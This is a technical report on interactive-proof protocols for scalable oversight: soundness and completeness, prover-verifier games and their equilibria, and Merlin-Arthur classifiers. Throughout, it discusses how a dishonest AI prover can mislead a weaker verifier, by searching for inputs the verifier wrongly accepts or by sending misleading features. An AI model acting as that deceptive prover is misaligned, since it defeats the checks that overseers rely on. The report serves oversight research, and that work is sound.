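# Soundness and completeness of interaction protocols for overseeing neural networks

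## What an interactive proof promises, and how the promise carries over to neural networks

In an interactive proof, two parties exchange messages under fixed rules, and then one accepts or rejects the other's claim. The *prover*, which makes the claim, may have enormous computing power but is not trusted. The *verifier*, which asks the questions and decides, is trusted but too weak to settle the claim alone. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the mid-1980s, and it became a central tool of cryptography and of complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. AI safety researchers later took it up because the same imbalance arises in *scalable oversight*, where people, or small AI systems that people trust, have to check the work of more capable AI systems.

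*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives an example from programming. A client describes in ordinary English what a program should do, leaving some requirements unstated. A strong AI system, the prover, writes a program that nobody can follow. A weaker AI system, which people trust but which could not have written the program, has to decide whether it meets the specification. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that nobody can practicably rewrite the description as a formal specification; if someone could, standard verification software could check the program. The weaker system therefore has to question the prover, for example about why a loop stops or which line handles an empty file.

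Formally, the task is a *decision problem*. Each input x pairs a specification with a program, X is the set of all such pairs, and S is the subset in which the program meets the specification. The prover always argues that x is in S, whether or not that is true.

### Completeness, soundness and validity

A proof procedure has to make it possible to prove true statements and impossible to prove false ones; Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, open their chapter on interactive proofs with a quotation to that effect. When the verifier tosses coins, both halves hold only up to some probability of error. Hammond and Adam-Day take over the classical definition, in which a prover and a verifier form an interactive proof system for S with errors c and s if they satisfy two conditions:

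- *Completeness:* for every x in S, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − c when it talks to the honest prover, i.e. the one that follows the protocol.
- *Soundness:* for every x outside S, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − s, whichever prover it talks to.

The number c is the completeness error and s the soundness error. The system is *valid* if c + s < 1.

Completeness requires only that some prover can persuade the verifier to accept working programs. Soundness must hold against every prover the definition admits, including one built solely to get broken programs accepted. *Statistical* soundness admits provers of unlimited computational power, which makes it stronger than *computational* soundness, which admits only provers that run in polynomial time, i.e. in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

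The errors must sum to less than 1 because a verifier can reach a sum of exactly 1 while ignoring the conversation. If it accepts with probability q whatever the prover says, its completeness error is 1 − q and its soundness error is q. Validity therefore means that the verifier accepts a true claim from the honest prover more often than it accepts any false claim from any prover. This margin must also not shrink too fast as inputs grow longer. Textbooks often fix both errors at 1/3, as *Lecture Notes 21* (Bun, 2023) does.

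Validity alone is a weak assurance. Suppose the soundness and completeness errors are both 1/3 and the prover submits 1,000 programs, of which 100 work. The verifier accepts about 67 of the working programs and up to 300 of the 900 broken ones, so about 82% of the accepted programs may be broken. This is possible because the soundness error s is the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim, while the chance that an accepted claim is false also depends on how many false claims are submitted. Acceptance by itself is good evidence only when s is very small. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026), which applies such protocols to language-model agents, illustrates what designers aim for. Its soundness error stays below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million, across six families of problems, and five of the six have no completeness error.

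A rejection is less informative than an acceptance. If the prover argues badly or refuses to answer, the verifier will reject true claims, and the definition allows this. A proof system for showing that a program works also does not provide one for showing that the program is broken.

### Two graphs that are not isomorphic

The classical example shows how a verifier can check what it cannot compute. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if one can rename the points of the first so that it becomes the second. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover simply sends the renaming. To prove that they are not is harder, since 20 points already allow more than 2 × 10¹⁸ renamings, and nobody knows a short certificate which shows that all of them fail. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991),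 showed that a conversation suffices. One round goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It shuffles the names of the points at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover answers which of the two graphs the verifier chose.
4. The verifier accepts if the answer is right.

Take four points. In graph A the lines run in a row, 1–2–3–4, and in graph B they join point 1 to each of the other three. Every shuffled copy of B has a point with three lines and no copy of A has one, so the prover always knows which graph the verifier chose. The completeness error is 0. (With four points the verifier could see the difference too; with thousands it may not.)

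Now let B be the row 2–4–1–3 instead. This is A with its points relabeled, so the prover's claim is false. Four points can form 12 different rows, and the prover receives each one with probability 1/12 whether the coin flip selected A or B. The message therefore contains no information about the coin flip, and the prover answers correctly with probability 1/2 however much computing power it has. The soundness error is 1/2.

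The verifier then repeats the round with a fresh coin and a fresh shuffle, and accepts only if every answer is right. An honest prover still always passes. A cheating prover passes 2 rounds with probability 1/4, 10 rounds with probability about 1 in 1,000, and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

Here the verifier has to hide its coin, because a prover that saw it could always answer correctly. But secrecy isn't necessary in general. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any protocol with k messages has a counterpart with k + 2 in which the verifier sends only random bits. For graphs on n points, as Bun explains, the prover can instead demonstrate how many different graphs the shuffling can produce. If neither graph has symmetries, the number is n! when the two are isomorphic and twice that when they are not. The verifier does still need randomness. If it tosses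 no coins, the prover can predict every question and send the whole conversation as a single written proof, so, as Goldreich and colleagues point out, interaction can't establish anything that a written proof couldn't.

Repetition also reduces error in systems where the honest prover sometimes fails, but the rule for acceptance has to change. With both errors at 1/3, a verifier that required success in all of 20 runs would accept an honest prover with probability (2/3)²⁰, about 0.0003. If it instead accepts when more than half the runs succeed, both errors shrink exponentially. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, bounds each error by e^(−n/18) after n runs, so 250 runs bring both below one in a million. A smaller gap between the probabilities of accepting true and false claims requires more runs. In the protocol that Bun uses for counting, the verifier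 accepts a true claim with probability at least 1/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/4. The system is valid even though the verifier may reject the honest prover two times in three, since 2/3 + 1/4 < 1. With the threshold midway, at 7/24 of the runs, the same inequality shows that about 4,000 runs bring both errors below one in a million.

These calculations assume fresh randomness in every run, an assumption that can fail with neural networks. If a neural verifier accepts a broken program because it misreads one line, it will probably misread that line again in the next run, so 20 acceptances are hardly more informative than one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists independent rounds among the idealisations behind Zhang and Sedoc's earlier guarantees for conversations between people and language models.

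### Four complexity classes

Complexity theorists group problems by the resources it takes to solve or check them. Four of their classes serve as labels for the power of oversight protocols:

- **NP** contains the problems in which every true claim has a short certificate that a machine without coins can check in polynomial time. Graph isomorphism belongs here, with the renaming as certificate.
- **MA** also has a single certificate, but the checker may toss coins and may err with bounded probability. The letters stand for Merlin, a wizard of unlimited ability, and Arthur, the king who does not trust him.
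- **PSPACE** contains every problem that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In a result published in 1992, Adi Shamir proved that these are exactly the problems for which one unlimited prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier.
- **NEXP** resembles NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that a polynomial-time verifier reaches this class if it can question two provers that cannot talk to each other.

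Each class includes the one before it. Most theorists believe that at least some of the classes are much larger than the one before, but of the four, they have proved only that NP and NEXP differ.

All four classes describe idealised machines and how the resources they need grow as inputs lengthen without limit. A trained network has a fixed size, and nobody has proved that it carries out any particular algorithm. The label PSPACE on a protocol for neural networks therefore describes what ideal players could establish under its rules. Hammond and Adam-Day write in their ethics statement that the methods lack the strength of the underlying theory when applied to machine learning, unlike in cryptography, and that nobody should take them to guarantee safety in their current form.

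### What the verifier spends

A protocol that gives the right answers may still be useless if the verifier has to work as hard as the prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) measures an interactive proof by the running times of the prover and verifier, the number of rounds and the number of bits exchanged. It calls a proof *doubly efficient* if the honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less, close to the time it takes to read the input. The definition still allows a dishonest prover unlimited computing power, so the efficiency does not come from weakening soundness.

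For neural verifiers and human judges the bill has further items, and the later comparison of protocols rests on five:

- *Running time.* A verifier that reruns every computation of the submitted program has saved nothing.
- *Rounds.* Each exchange makes the verifier wait for the prover, and if a person answers, it takes up that person's patience as well.
- *Communication.* The verifier has to read whatever the prover writes.
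- *Labelled examples.* A verifier that learns its questions needs programs about which somebody has already established whether they work.
- *Oracle queries.* Some questions only an outside authority can answer.

An *oracle* is a black box that a computation can query but cannot inspect. If the client wanted error messages that "sound friendly", no formula can determine whether a message does, so the verifier has to ask the client. Human judgment is then the oracle. A large database can also be an oracle. Because people are slow and expensive, the number of queries may matter more than anything else on the list. *How to Avoid Debate* therefore requires that the number of queries grow more slowly than the length of the computation under review.

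Oracles also limit which theorems one can borrow. A result *relativises* if it stays true whatever oracle the computation and the parties can consult, and many results about interactive proofs do not. *Lecture Notes 22*, from the same course as Bun's notes on graphs, describes an oracle A, constructed by Lance Fortnow and Sipser, for which some problems have no interactive proof even when the verifier can consult A. False claims in these problems have short certificates that can be checked with access to A. Polynomial memory is enough to solve such problems with any oracle, so Shamir's equation between interactive proofs and PSPACE fails for A. His proof depends on the inner structure of the computation, which a black box hides. Shamir's theorem therefore does not show that a single prover can justify any long chain of reasoning that appeals to human judgment along the way. *Efficient Scalable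 Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) is among the papers that respond by designing proofs that do relativise.

### From a protocol to a game between networks

In a classical interactive proof, a mathematician writes the verifier's questions in advance. Nobody knows the right questions for a specification in ordinary English, so Hammond and Adam-Day let the verifier learn them. Learning requires a score, and since each player learns to improve its own score, the protocol is a game.

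They call the general form a *messaging game*. It specifies the players, the messages each may send, the *channels* (groups of players who read one another's messages), and a rule for who may speak in which channel at each step. A player sees only the channels it belongs to, so the verifier can separately ask two provers the same question about a piece of code and compare their answers. The game ends when the verifier outputs 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Each player has a *loss*, a number it is trained to minimize, and its strategy is whatever its network computes with the current parameters.

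A *prover-verifier game* is a messaging game that must also meet four conditions: the deciding verifier's loss falls exactly when its answers become more accurate; the verifiers cannot solve the problem without informative provers; any prover could solve it; and the interests of provers and verifiers diverge in at least some cases. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which the prover gains whenever the verifier accepts. Their interests therefore align if the program works and conflict if it does not, which mirrors the split between completeness and soundness.

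Two kinds of equilibrium describe what such players might settle on. Lᵥ(v, p) and Lₚ(v, p) are the verifier's and prover's losses when the verifier plays v and the prover plays p. A pair (v, p) is a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. In a *verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium*, the verifier commits first and anticipates the prover's reply. It chooses the v that minimises Lᵥ(v, p(v)), where p(v) is the prover's best response to v. If the prover has several best responses, Hammond and Adam-Day take p(v) to be the one that is worst for the verifier.

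A small example, modelled on a task that Anil and colleagues analyse, shows how much the order matters. Half the submitted programs work. The prover can always send a message that contains no evidence, but for a working program it can instead send evidence that exists only for working programs. The verifier sees only what the prover sends. The prover's loss is −log of the probability that the verifier accepts.

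If the verifier commits first to accepting only on evidence, the prover's best response is to send evidence whenever it has any, and the verifier makes no mistakes. If the prover commits first, it does better by never sending evidence. The verifier can then do no better than accept with probability 1/2, so the prover's loss is log 2 (about 0.69) on every program. If the prover instead committed to sending evidence for working programs, a message without evidence would reveal a broken one, the verifier would reject it with certainty, and the prover's loss on it would be infinite. If both choose at once, the outcome in which the prover sends evidence and the verifier relies on it is a Nash equilibrium. So is the outcome in which the prover never sends evidence and the verifier ignores its messages, because neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

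Anil and colleagues compare eight orderings, which differ in when each player commits and whether the players already know the input. They assume that the prover sends the verifier a single message and that an error-free strategy is available to the verifier network.

| Order of commitment | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What goes wrong |
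|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first; the input comes to light afterwards (two orderings) | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both at once, then the input | yes | no | "coordination problem": neither can adopt a protocol alone |
| Prover, then verifier, then the input | no | no | "flood-the-zone": the prover drowns out all information |
| The input comes to light before the verifier commits (four orderings) | no | no | "trivial verifier": it fixes the right answer for this one input and learns no way of checking |

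The verifier has to lead because soundness requires its rule to hold up against whatever a prover does in reply, and a player who commits first has to plan for any reply the other might make.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

A claim that a training method "yields sound proofs" can mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that a good verifier exists, that the equilibria of the training game are good verifiers, or that training produces a good verifier.

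Complexity theory settles whether a good verifier exists for idealised machines, but for neural networks its existence is an assumption. If no setting of a network's parameters lets it tell good arguments from bad, even the best-designed game will not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that the classical verifier, unlike a language model, is an algorithm that executes every check exactly. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language-model verifier working near the limit of its competence may reject sound arguments and miss the flaws in bad ones, so that completeness and soundness fail together. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, the answers its verifier accepted and those it rejected were almost equally accurate.

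Whether an equilibrium gives a good verifier depends on the losses as well as on the order of play. The favourable rows of the table hold under Anil and colleagues' assumptions. Hammond and Adam-Day show by counterexample that, without those assumptions, the match between equilibria and good verifiers can fail in both directions, and they restore it by using different losses. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar equivalence for a game in which the prover only rewrites another system's solution in a form that the verifier can check. These theorems do not cover how the players would reach an equilibrium.

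Training is the least settled part, partly because soundness is defined by the *worst-case loss*, the verifier's error on the input where it does worst, while ordinary training lowers the average. If one broken program out of 10,000 equally likely ones fools the verifier every time, and the verifier makes no other errors, its average error is 0.0001 but its soundness error is 1. A training set of 1,000 random examples misses that program about nine times in ten, but a capable prover that can choose which program to submit will find it if it searches.

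The other obstacle is that the verifier, as the leader, can improve its strategy only by working out how the prover would readjust to each small change. The exact calculation requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter of the prover, which means 10¹⁸ entries for a prover with a billion parameters. Hammond and Adam-Day call this computation intractable for large provers. Approximations exist, but some may fail to converge.

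Anil and colleagues avoid this calculation. In their setting every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so they train towards a Nash equilibrium and then test whether they have found one of the good ones. To do this, they freeze the verifier and either keep training the prover against it or optimise the messages directly to make the verifier accept them. High accuracy during training is not a sufficient test, because the verifier may have learned to rely on an accidental pattern in its training prover's messages, which another prover might not share. They concede that a verifier that passes their test may still accept false proofs that their search was too weak to find.

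## One message, then a decision: the first prover-verifier game and Merlin-Arthur classifiers

In the shortest protocol, the prover sends one message and the verifier gives a verdict. Anil and colleagues built their prover-verifier game this way. In the programming example, the prover attaches a note to the program, such as a list of the lines that handle unusual files. The verifier reads both, then accepts or rejects without being able to ask about anything the note leaves out.

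### Two losses and an equilibrium theorem

Let y be 1 if program x works and 0 if it does not. The prover sends a message z, which may depend on x, and the verifier then accepts with probability v(x, z). Anil and colleagues score both players with logarithms, averaged over the distribution of inputs:

- *Verifier's loss:* Lᵥ is the average of −log of the probability that the verifier gives to the right answer, i.e. v(x, z) if y = 1 and 1 − v(x, z) if y = 0.
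- *Prover's loss:* Lₚ is the average of −log v(x, z), whether or not the program works.

Suppose the verifier accepts with probability 0.9. If the program works, each player's loss is about 0.11. If it is broken, the prover's loss is still 0.11, but the verifier's is 2.30.

The prover's strategy is a function from inputs to messages. The verifier has a set of base rules, each of which maps an input and a message to "accept" or "reject". Its strategy assigns weights to these rules, and it can pick a rule at random according to those weights. Both players can also ignore the input. The theorem needs one strong assumption, that the base rules include a perfect rule v*. For any program, some message makes v* accept if and only if the program works.

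Under this assumption, the favourable rows of the earlier table hold: if the verifier commits before the input is revealed, the equilibria are exactly the proof systems with both errors at zero. The verifier can achieve zero loss by committing to v*, because a prover rewarded for acceptance will send the convincing message whenever it has one. The verifier's loss is therefore zero in any equilibrium. If every input has positive probability, zero average loss means that the verifier makes no mistake on any input. No other message could have made the verifier accept a broken program either, since the prover would have sent that message. Conversely, a verifier that is already complete and sound has zero loss, so it cannot improve by changing its rule.

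The logarithm causes a small problem here. Against v*, the prover's loss on a broken program is −log 0, which is infinite, so its average loss is infinite whatever it does. Strictly speaking, it then has no incentive to send convincing messages for working programs either. The proof works if the prover minimises its loss on each input separately, which is how Anil and colleagues reason. In their training runs, *label smoothing* keeps the verifier from becoming completely certain, so all losses stay finite.

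### Why zero soundness error means NP

The assumption of a perfect rule limits which problems the protocol can handle. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that any problem that has an interactive proof with a soundness error of exactly zero lies in NP, however many rounds the proof takes. The certificate that NP requires is a record of one complete run that ended in acceptance, including the verifier's coin tosses. Such a run exists for every true claim, since the honest prover succeeds at least sometimes, but for no false claim, because even one accepting run would make the soundness error positive.

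A verifier that uses no randomness faces the same limit, since its soundness error can only be 0 or 1 and a valid system needs it to be 0. Requiring a *completeness* error of zero, by contrast, doesn't reduce the set of problems that have interactive proofs. Martin Fürer and colleagues showed in 1989 that every problem with an interactive proof has one in which the honest prover never fails.

The limit matters for the programming example. There is often a short certificate that a program is broken, namely an input on which it gives the wrong output. But showing that a program works on every input of a given length means covering exponentially many cases, and nobody knows how to certify such claims briefly in general, even when the specification is formal. The protocol for graphs that are not isomorphic avoids the limit because its verifier sends the prover a shuffled graph and tolerates a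 soundness error that repetition makes small but never zero. The one-message game allows neither a message from the verifier nor any soundness error.

### What small networks learned

Anil and colleagues also studied whether training finds the good equilibria. In their simplest task, which underlies the earlier example of evidence that exists only for working programs, the verifier sees only the message. They prove that for this task, ordinary gradient descent with both players updating simultaneously leads to the desired protocol. The prover learns to send evidence for every true claim, and the verifier learns to accept exactly when it receives evidence, up to the small uncertainty that label smoothing imposes.

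The mechanism is a kind of unravelling. Suppose half the claims are true, and the prover sends evidence for half of the true ones and a blank message otherwise. One in three blank messages then comes from a true claim, so the verifier accepts a blank message with probability 1/3, but it almost always accepts evidence. The prover therefore does better by sending evidence more often. Once it sends evidence for 90% of the true claims, only one in 11 blank messages comes from a true claim, which gives the prover an even stronger incentive to send evidence.

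The proof requires that the verifier learn much faster than the prover and that the prover initially send every permitted message with some positive probability. The second condition keeps the players from getting stuck in the bad Nash equilibrium where neither uses evidence, because the verifier sees at least a few examples of evidence and learns what it means. If the prover instead takes the verifier's reaction into account as it learns, it ends up sending only blanks.

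The harder of their two experiments used 10 × 10 pixel images, each with a single blue or red plus sign. The prover always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only parts of the image and uses the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers, to choose which parts. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when it was blue, and otherwise the location of whatever patch looked most convincing.

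Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and attacked it in the two ways described earlier. It still accepted all the true claims. It rejected all the false ones when they trained the prover further, and 99% when they optimised the messages directly. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims under either attack, which is unsurprising, since it had never met a message designed to mislead it. (The tables label these figures "precision", the share of acceptances that are correct. But a verifier that accepts every true claim cannot have a precision of zero, and the captions also speak of *specificity*, the share of false claims rejected, which fits.)

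The 99% comes from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier did best against optimised messages, and the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. It is also an average, whereas soundness depends on the worst image. Playing against an adversary made a great difference on this toy problem, but the experiment did not produce a proof system in the sense of the theorem. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) later trained language models on a variant of the game.

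### Proposition 7 and its example

A perfect rule is hard for a neural network to learn, so Hammond and Adam-Day consider how much of the theorem still holds when the verifier has no such rule and has to randomise. In Proposition 7, they claim that there is a one-message game with a valid proof system, even one with no completeness error, in which being a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for validity. They argue from a single example, and only half of the argument holds.

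The inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the claim is true for the odd ones. Inputs 0, 1 and 2 each have probability a, and input 3 has probability 1 − 3a. The prover can choose among three functions to compute its message from the input x: p₁(x) = x mod 2, p₂(x) = 2 − |x − 2|, and p₃(x) = x.

| Prover's function | Input 0 (false) | Input 1 (true) | Input 2 (false) | Input 3 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
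| p₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p₂ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| p₃ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The verifier mixes three rules. Rule v₁ accepts messages 1 and 2, rule v₂ accepts messages 0 and 1, and rule v₃ accepts everything. Every rule accepts message 1, and the prover can send it only for true claims, so it works as evidence.

Hammond and Adam-Day print the first row as 1, 0, 1, 0, which contradicts their formula for p₁. With the misprinted row, the prover could send message 1 for the false input 0, every possible verifier would have a soundness error of 1, and there would be no valid proof system for the proposition to describe. Their later calculations agree with the formula, so the formula is presumably what they meant.

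With the formula, the half on necessity is correct. Let the verifier put weight 5/8 on v₁ and 3/8 on v₂. If the prover uses p₁, the verifier accepts every true claim, and it accepts no false claim with probability above 5/8 whatever the prover does, so the system is valid. But for input 2 the prover does better sending message 2, which the verifier accepts with probability 5/8, than message 0, which it accepts with probability 3/8. Switching from p₁ to p₂ lowers the prover's loss from about 1.96a to 1.45a, so the pair is valid but not an equilibrium.

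This failure is mild because validity is a weak requirement that many different weights meet, so missing one valid verifier does no harm if training finds another. An invalid equilibrium would be much worse, since a developer could solve the game perfectly and still end up with a verifier whose output proves nothing.

For that half, Hammond and Adam-Day claim that in the only equilibrium the prover uses p₃, while the verifier puts weight 3a/2 on each of v₁ and v₂ and the rest on v₃. Such a verifier would indeed be invalid for a up to 2/9. They reason that the verifier rejects input 3 unless the prover uses p₃, so it must accept nearly everything to give the prover a reason to use p₃. But p₁ and p₂ both send message 1 for input 3, and all three rules accept message 1. p₂ and p₃ differ only on this input, where p₂ always succeeds and p₃ succeeds only if the verifier applies v₃. The prover therefore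 has no reason to use p₃, and the verifier has no reason to use v₃, which would only make it accept more false claims.

To find the actual equilibrium, let w₁ and w₂ be the verifier's weights on the first two rules. The verifier then rejects input 0 with probability w₁ and, when the prover uses p₂, rejects input 2 with probability w₂. Its loss is −a(log w₁ + log w₂), which is smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 1/2. Giving more weight to v₂ would only make the prover switch to p₁ and send message 0 for both false inputs. The completeness error is then 0 and the soundness error 1/2, so the equilibrium is valid. The version that Hammond and Adam-Day published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 contains the same row and argument. The example shows that equilibrium is not necessary for validity but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

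### How a low average loss can hide an invalid verifier

It is not sufficient in general, because of the averaging. The following example is this report's own. To keep the arithmetic simple, each rule's verdict depends only on the claim, not on the prover's message.

| Claim | Probability | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim 1 | 0.45 | **accepts** | rejects | rejects |
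| False claim 2 | 0.45 | rejects | **accepts** | rejects |
| True claim | 0.05 | accepts | accepts | **rejects** |
| False claim 3 | 0.05 | rejects | rejects | **accepts** |

The errors are in bold. Rules A and B each give the wrong answer on one common claim, and rule C gives the wrong answer on both rare ones. If the verifier flips a fair coin to choose between A and B, it always accepts the true claim and accepts each common false claim with probability 1/2. Its completeness error is 0 and its soundness error is 0.5, which is valid, and repetition with fresh coin flips would make the soundness error arbitrarily low.

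A verifier that minimises its average log loss instead puts most of its weight on C. Let g be the weight on C and split the rest equally between A and B, which is the best split because the two rules are symmetric. The verifier then judges each common claim correctly with probability (1 + g)/2 and each rare claim correctly with probability 1 − g. Its loss is −0.9 log((1 + g)/2) − 0.1 log(1 − g), and setting the derivative to zero gives g = 0.8. The loss is then about 0.26, compared with 0.62 for the equal mixture of A and B. But the verifier now rejects the true claim and accepts the third false claim with probability 0.8 each. These error probabilities sum to 1.6, and repetition would increase both, since the majority verdict on each rare claim is wrong.

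Anil and colleagues also let the verifier reject everything, which changes the result here because 95% of the claims are false. The best mixture then gives rule C no weight and is barely valid, with a completeness error of about 0.895 and a soundness error of about 0.053. But the problem returns if there is also a common true claim that A, B and C all judge correctly. If the three common claims have probability 0.3 each and the rare ones stay at 0.05 each, the best mixture puts weight 5/7 on rule C and none on rejecting or accepting everything, and both errors are 5/7, or about 0.71.

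This doesn't quite repair Proposition 7, because Hammond and Adam-Day's definition of a prover-verifier game also requires the verifier to need the prover's messages, and messages play no part here. It does show the problem with log loss, which weights each claim by how often it comes up, while validity depends on the worst true claim and the worst false claim, however rare. When a perfect rule exists, the two aims coincide, since zero average loss means zero loss on every claim. But when the verifier has to trade one mistake against another, the rule with the lowest average loss may not be valid. Hammond and Adam-Day propose scoring the players by their worst-case loss instead.

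### Merlin, Morgana and a verifier that may answer "Don't know"

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, also do without the perfect rule. They observe that for many classification problems no strategy is perfectly complete and sound when certificate size is limited. They keep the single message, measure how often the verifier errs, and use these error rates to derive how informative the message must have been.

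In Merlin-Arthur classifiers, the message is a *feature*, a part of the input such as a patch of an image or one field of a form. The input belongs to one of two classes. Two provers see the whole input, and each picks one feature from it. Merlin wants the verifier, Arthur, to name the right class, and Morgana wants him to name the wrong one. Arthur receives a single feature without knowing who sent it, and he can name either class or answer "Don't know". The provers can't invent features, because each feature must be present in the input.

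The aim is to find out which part of an input a classifier's decision rests on, and Morgana is there to prevent one kind of cheating. Suppose each image shows either a boat or an island, and all of them include sea and sky. If Merlin and Arthur train together for accuracy alone, they may settle on a code in which Merlin shows a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur is then always right, although the patches themselves contain no information about what is in the picture. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur a patch of sky from a picture of a boat, which makes him answer "island". He can protect himself by answering "Don't know" to both sea and sky, but then Merlin can't use the code either and has to show something that only boats or only islands have.

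The losses encode these aims. Let R be the probability that Arthur assigns to the correct class and N the probability that he assigns to "Don't know".

- *Merlin* minimises −log R.
- *Morgana* maximises −log(R + N).
- *Arthur* minimises (1 − γ) times Merlin's loss plus γ times the quantity that Morgana maximises, each computed on the feature that the prover in question sent.

Arthur is not penalized for answering "don't know" if the feature came from Morgana, but the answer counts as a failure if the feature came from Merlin. The weight on soundness is set by γ, a number between 0 and 1, which Wäldchen and colleagues set above 0.5 in their experiments. In the game of Anil and colleagues, a single prover fills both roles. Wäldchen and colleagues object on practical grounds that with many classes and a prover that argues for a random one, the verifier would rarely receive a certificate for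 the right class, whereas Merlin always tries to supply one.

Hammond and Adam-Day list this protocol under MA, but the guarantee Wäldchen and colleagues prove for trained networks does not depend on that label.

### From error rates to informative features

The guarantee concerns *precision*. Merlin chooses a feature from a randomly drawn input, and a second input is then drawn at random from all those that contain the same feature. Precision is the probability that the two inputs belong to the same class. If the classes are equally common, an uninformative feature such as a patch of sky has a precision of 1/2. A precision of 1 means that the feature determines the class.

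The bound uses two error rates, each taken for the class where it is higher. The first, e_c, is the share of inputs in a class on which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's feature. The second, e_s, is the share on which Morgana gets him to name the wrong class. These rates are weaker than the completeness and soundness errors defined earlier because they average over the inputs in a class, and because e_s refers to one particular Morgana, whereas soundness refers to every possible prover. But anyone can measure them on a test set.

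If Morgana is perfect, she finds a misleading feature whenever there is one. The precision is then exactly 1 on the inputs where Arthur succeeds with both provers. When Merlin uses a feature to convince Arthur that one of these inputs is a boat, no island among them can contain that feature, because Morgana would have sent it and Arthur would have failed. So if Arthur fails on only 2% of inputs, the precision is exactly 1 on the other 98%.

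The precision over *all* inputs can still be below 98%. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with 14 images. The first class has six images with one fish each and a seventh with six pieces of fruit. The second class has six images with one piece of fruit each and a seventh with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, and Arthur answers accordingly. He errs only on the two images with six objects, which is one input in seven. But each individual fish appears in exactly one image of each class, and so does each piece of fruit, so the precision is 1/2 and the features give Arthur no information about the class.

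The trick works because Merlin can spread the features over many images in one class, while Morgana can use them against Arthur only in the one image where they all sit together. Wäldchen and colleagues measure this imbalance by the *asymmetric feature correlation*, κ. For a set F of features, look only at inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature z in F and a class l, compute the ratio

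κ_l(z, F) = (share of these inputs in the other class that contain z) / (share of these inputs in class l that contain z).

Each of these inputs in class l has a largest ratio among the features it contains, and κ is the highest average of these largest ratios that any choice of F and l can produce. In the example, let F be the fruit and l the second class. Only one image in the first class contains fruit, and it contains every piece, so the upper share is 1. Each piece appears in one of six images in the second class, so the lower share is 1/6. This gives κ = 6.

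The second quantity, α, measures how strong Morgana is relative to Merlin. Among the inputs that contain a feature by which Merlin convinces Arthur of class l, take Morgana's success rate on those that belong to the other class and divide it by Merlin's success rate on those that belong to l. The smaller of the two ratios, one for each class, is α. Morgana therefore need not be perfect. It is enough that she finds the features that Merlin uses about as reliably as he does. With B for the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, the bound is

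precision ≥ 1 − e_c − (κ/α)e_s / (1 − e_c + (κ/α)e_s/B).

In the example, e_c and e_s are both 1/7, κ is 6, and α and B are 1. Both (κ/α)e_s and 1 − e_c equal 6/7, so the fraction is 1/2 and the bound is 1 − 1/7 − 1/2, or about 0.357. The true precision, 0.5, is above this bound, but the naive estimate of one minus both error rates is 0.714, which is too high. With n kinds of fish and fruit, the bound becomes 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), which approaches the true value as n grows, so the formula cannot be improved much in general.

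### What the bound takes on trust

Even when both error rates are low, the bound is weak if κ/α is large. For a classifier with e_c at 5%, e_s at 1% and classes of equal size, the precision is at least 0.94 if κ/α is 1. The bound falls to about 0.78 if κ/α is 20, and to about 0.44 if it is 100, which is no longer informative.

Nobody knows how to compute κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the largest number of features in a single input. For images, however, this bound is roughly the number of pixels if features are rectangles of a fixed size, and exponential in the number of pixels if any set of pixels counts as a feature. They assume κ is moderate, and conjecture that if a dataset contains a feature set like the fish and the fruit, Merlin would find it hard to discover. The conjecture is plausible for a Merlin that training produces more or less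 by accident, but less so for one that somebody designed to deceive.

α raises a different difficulty. Suppose Morgana finds only one in ten of the misleading features that a Merlin-like search would find. The measured e_s will then be about ten times too low, and the bound corrects for it only if somebody knows that α is about 0.1. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be large as long as the algorithm behind Morgana is at least as powerful as the one behind Merlin. They imagine an auditor who tests a company's hiring classifier with a Morgana of the auditor's own, and they note that the test depends on the auditor having as much computing power as the company. For small inputs the auditor can simply try everything: there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven fields out of 14.

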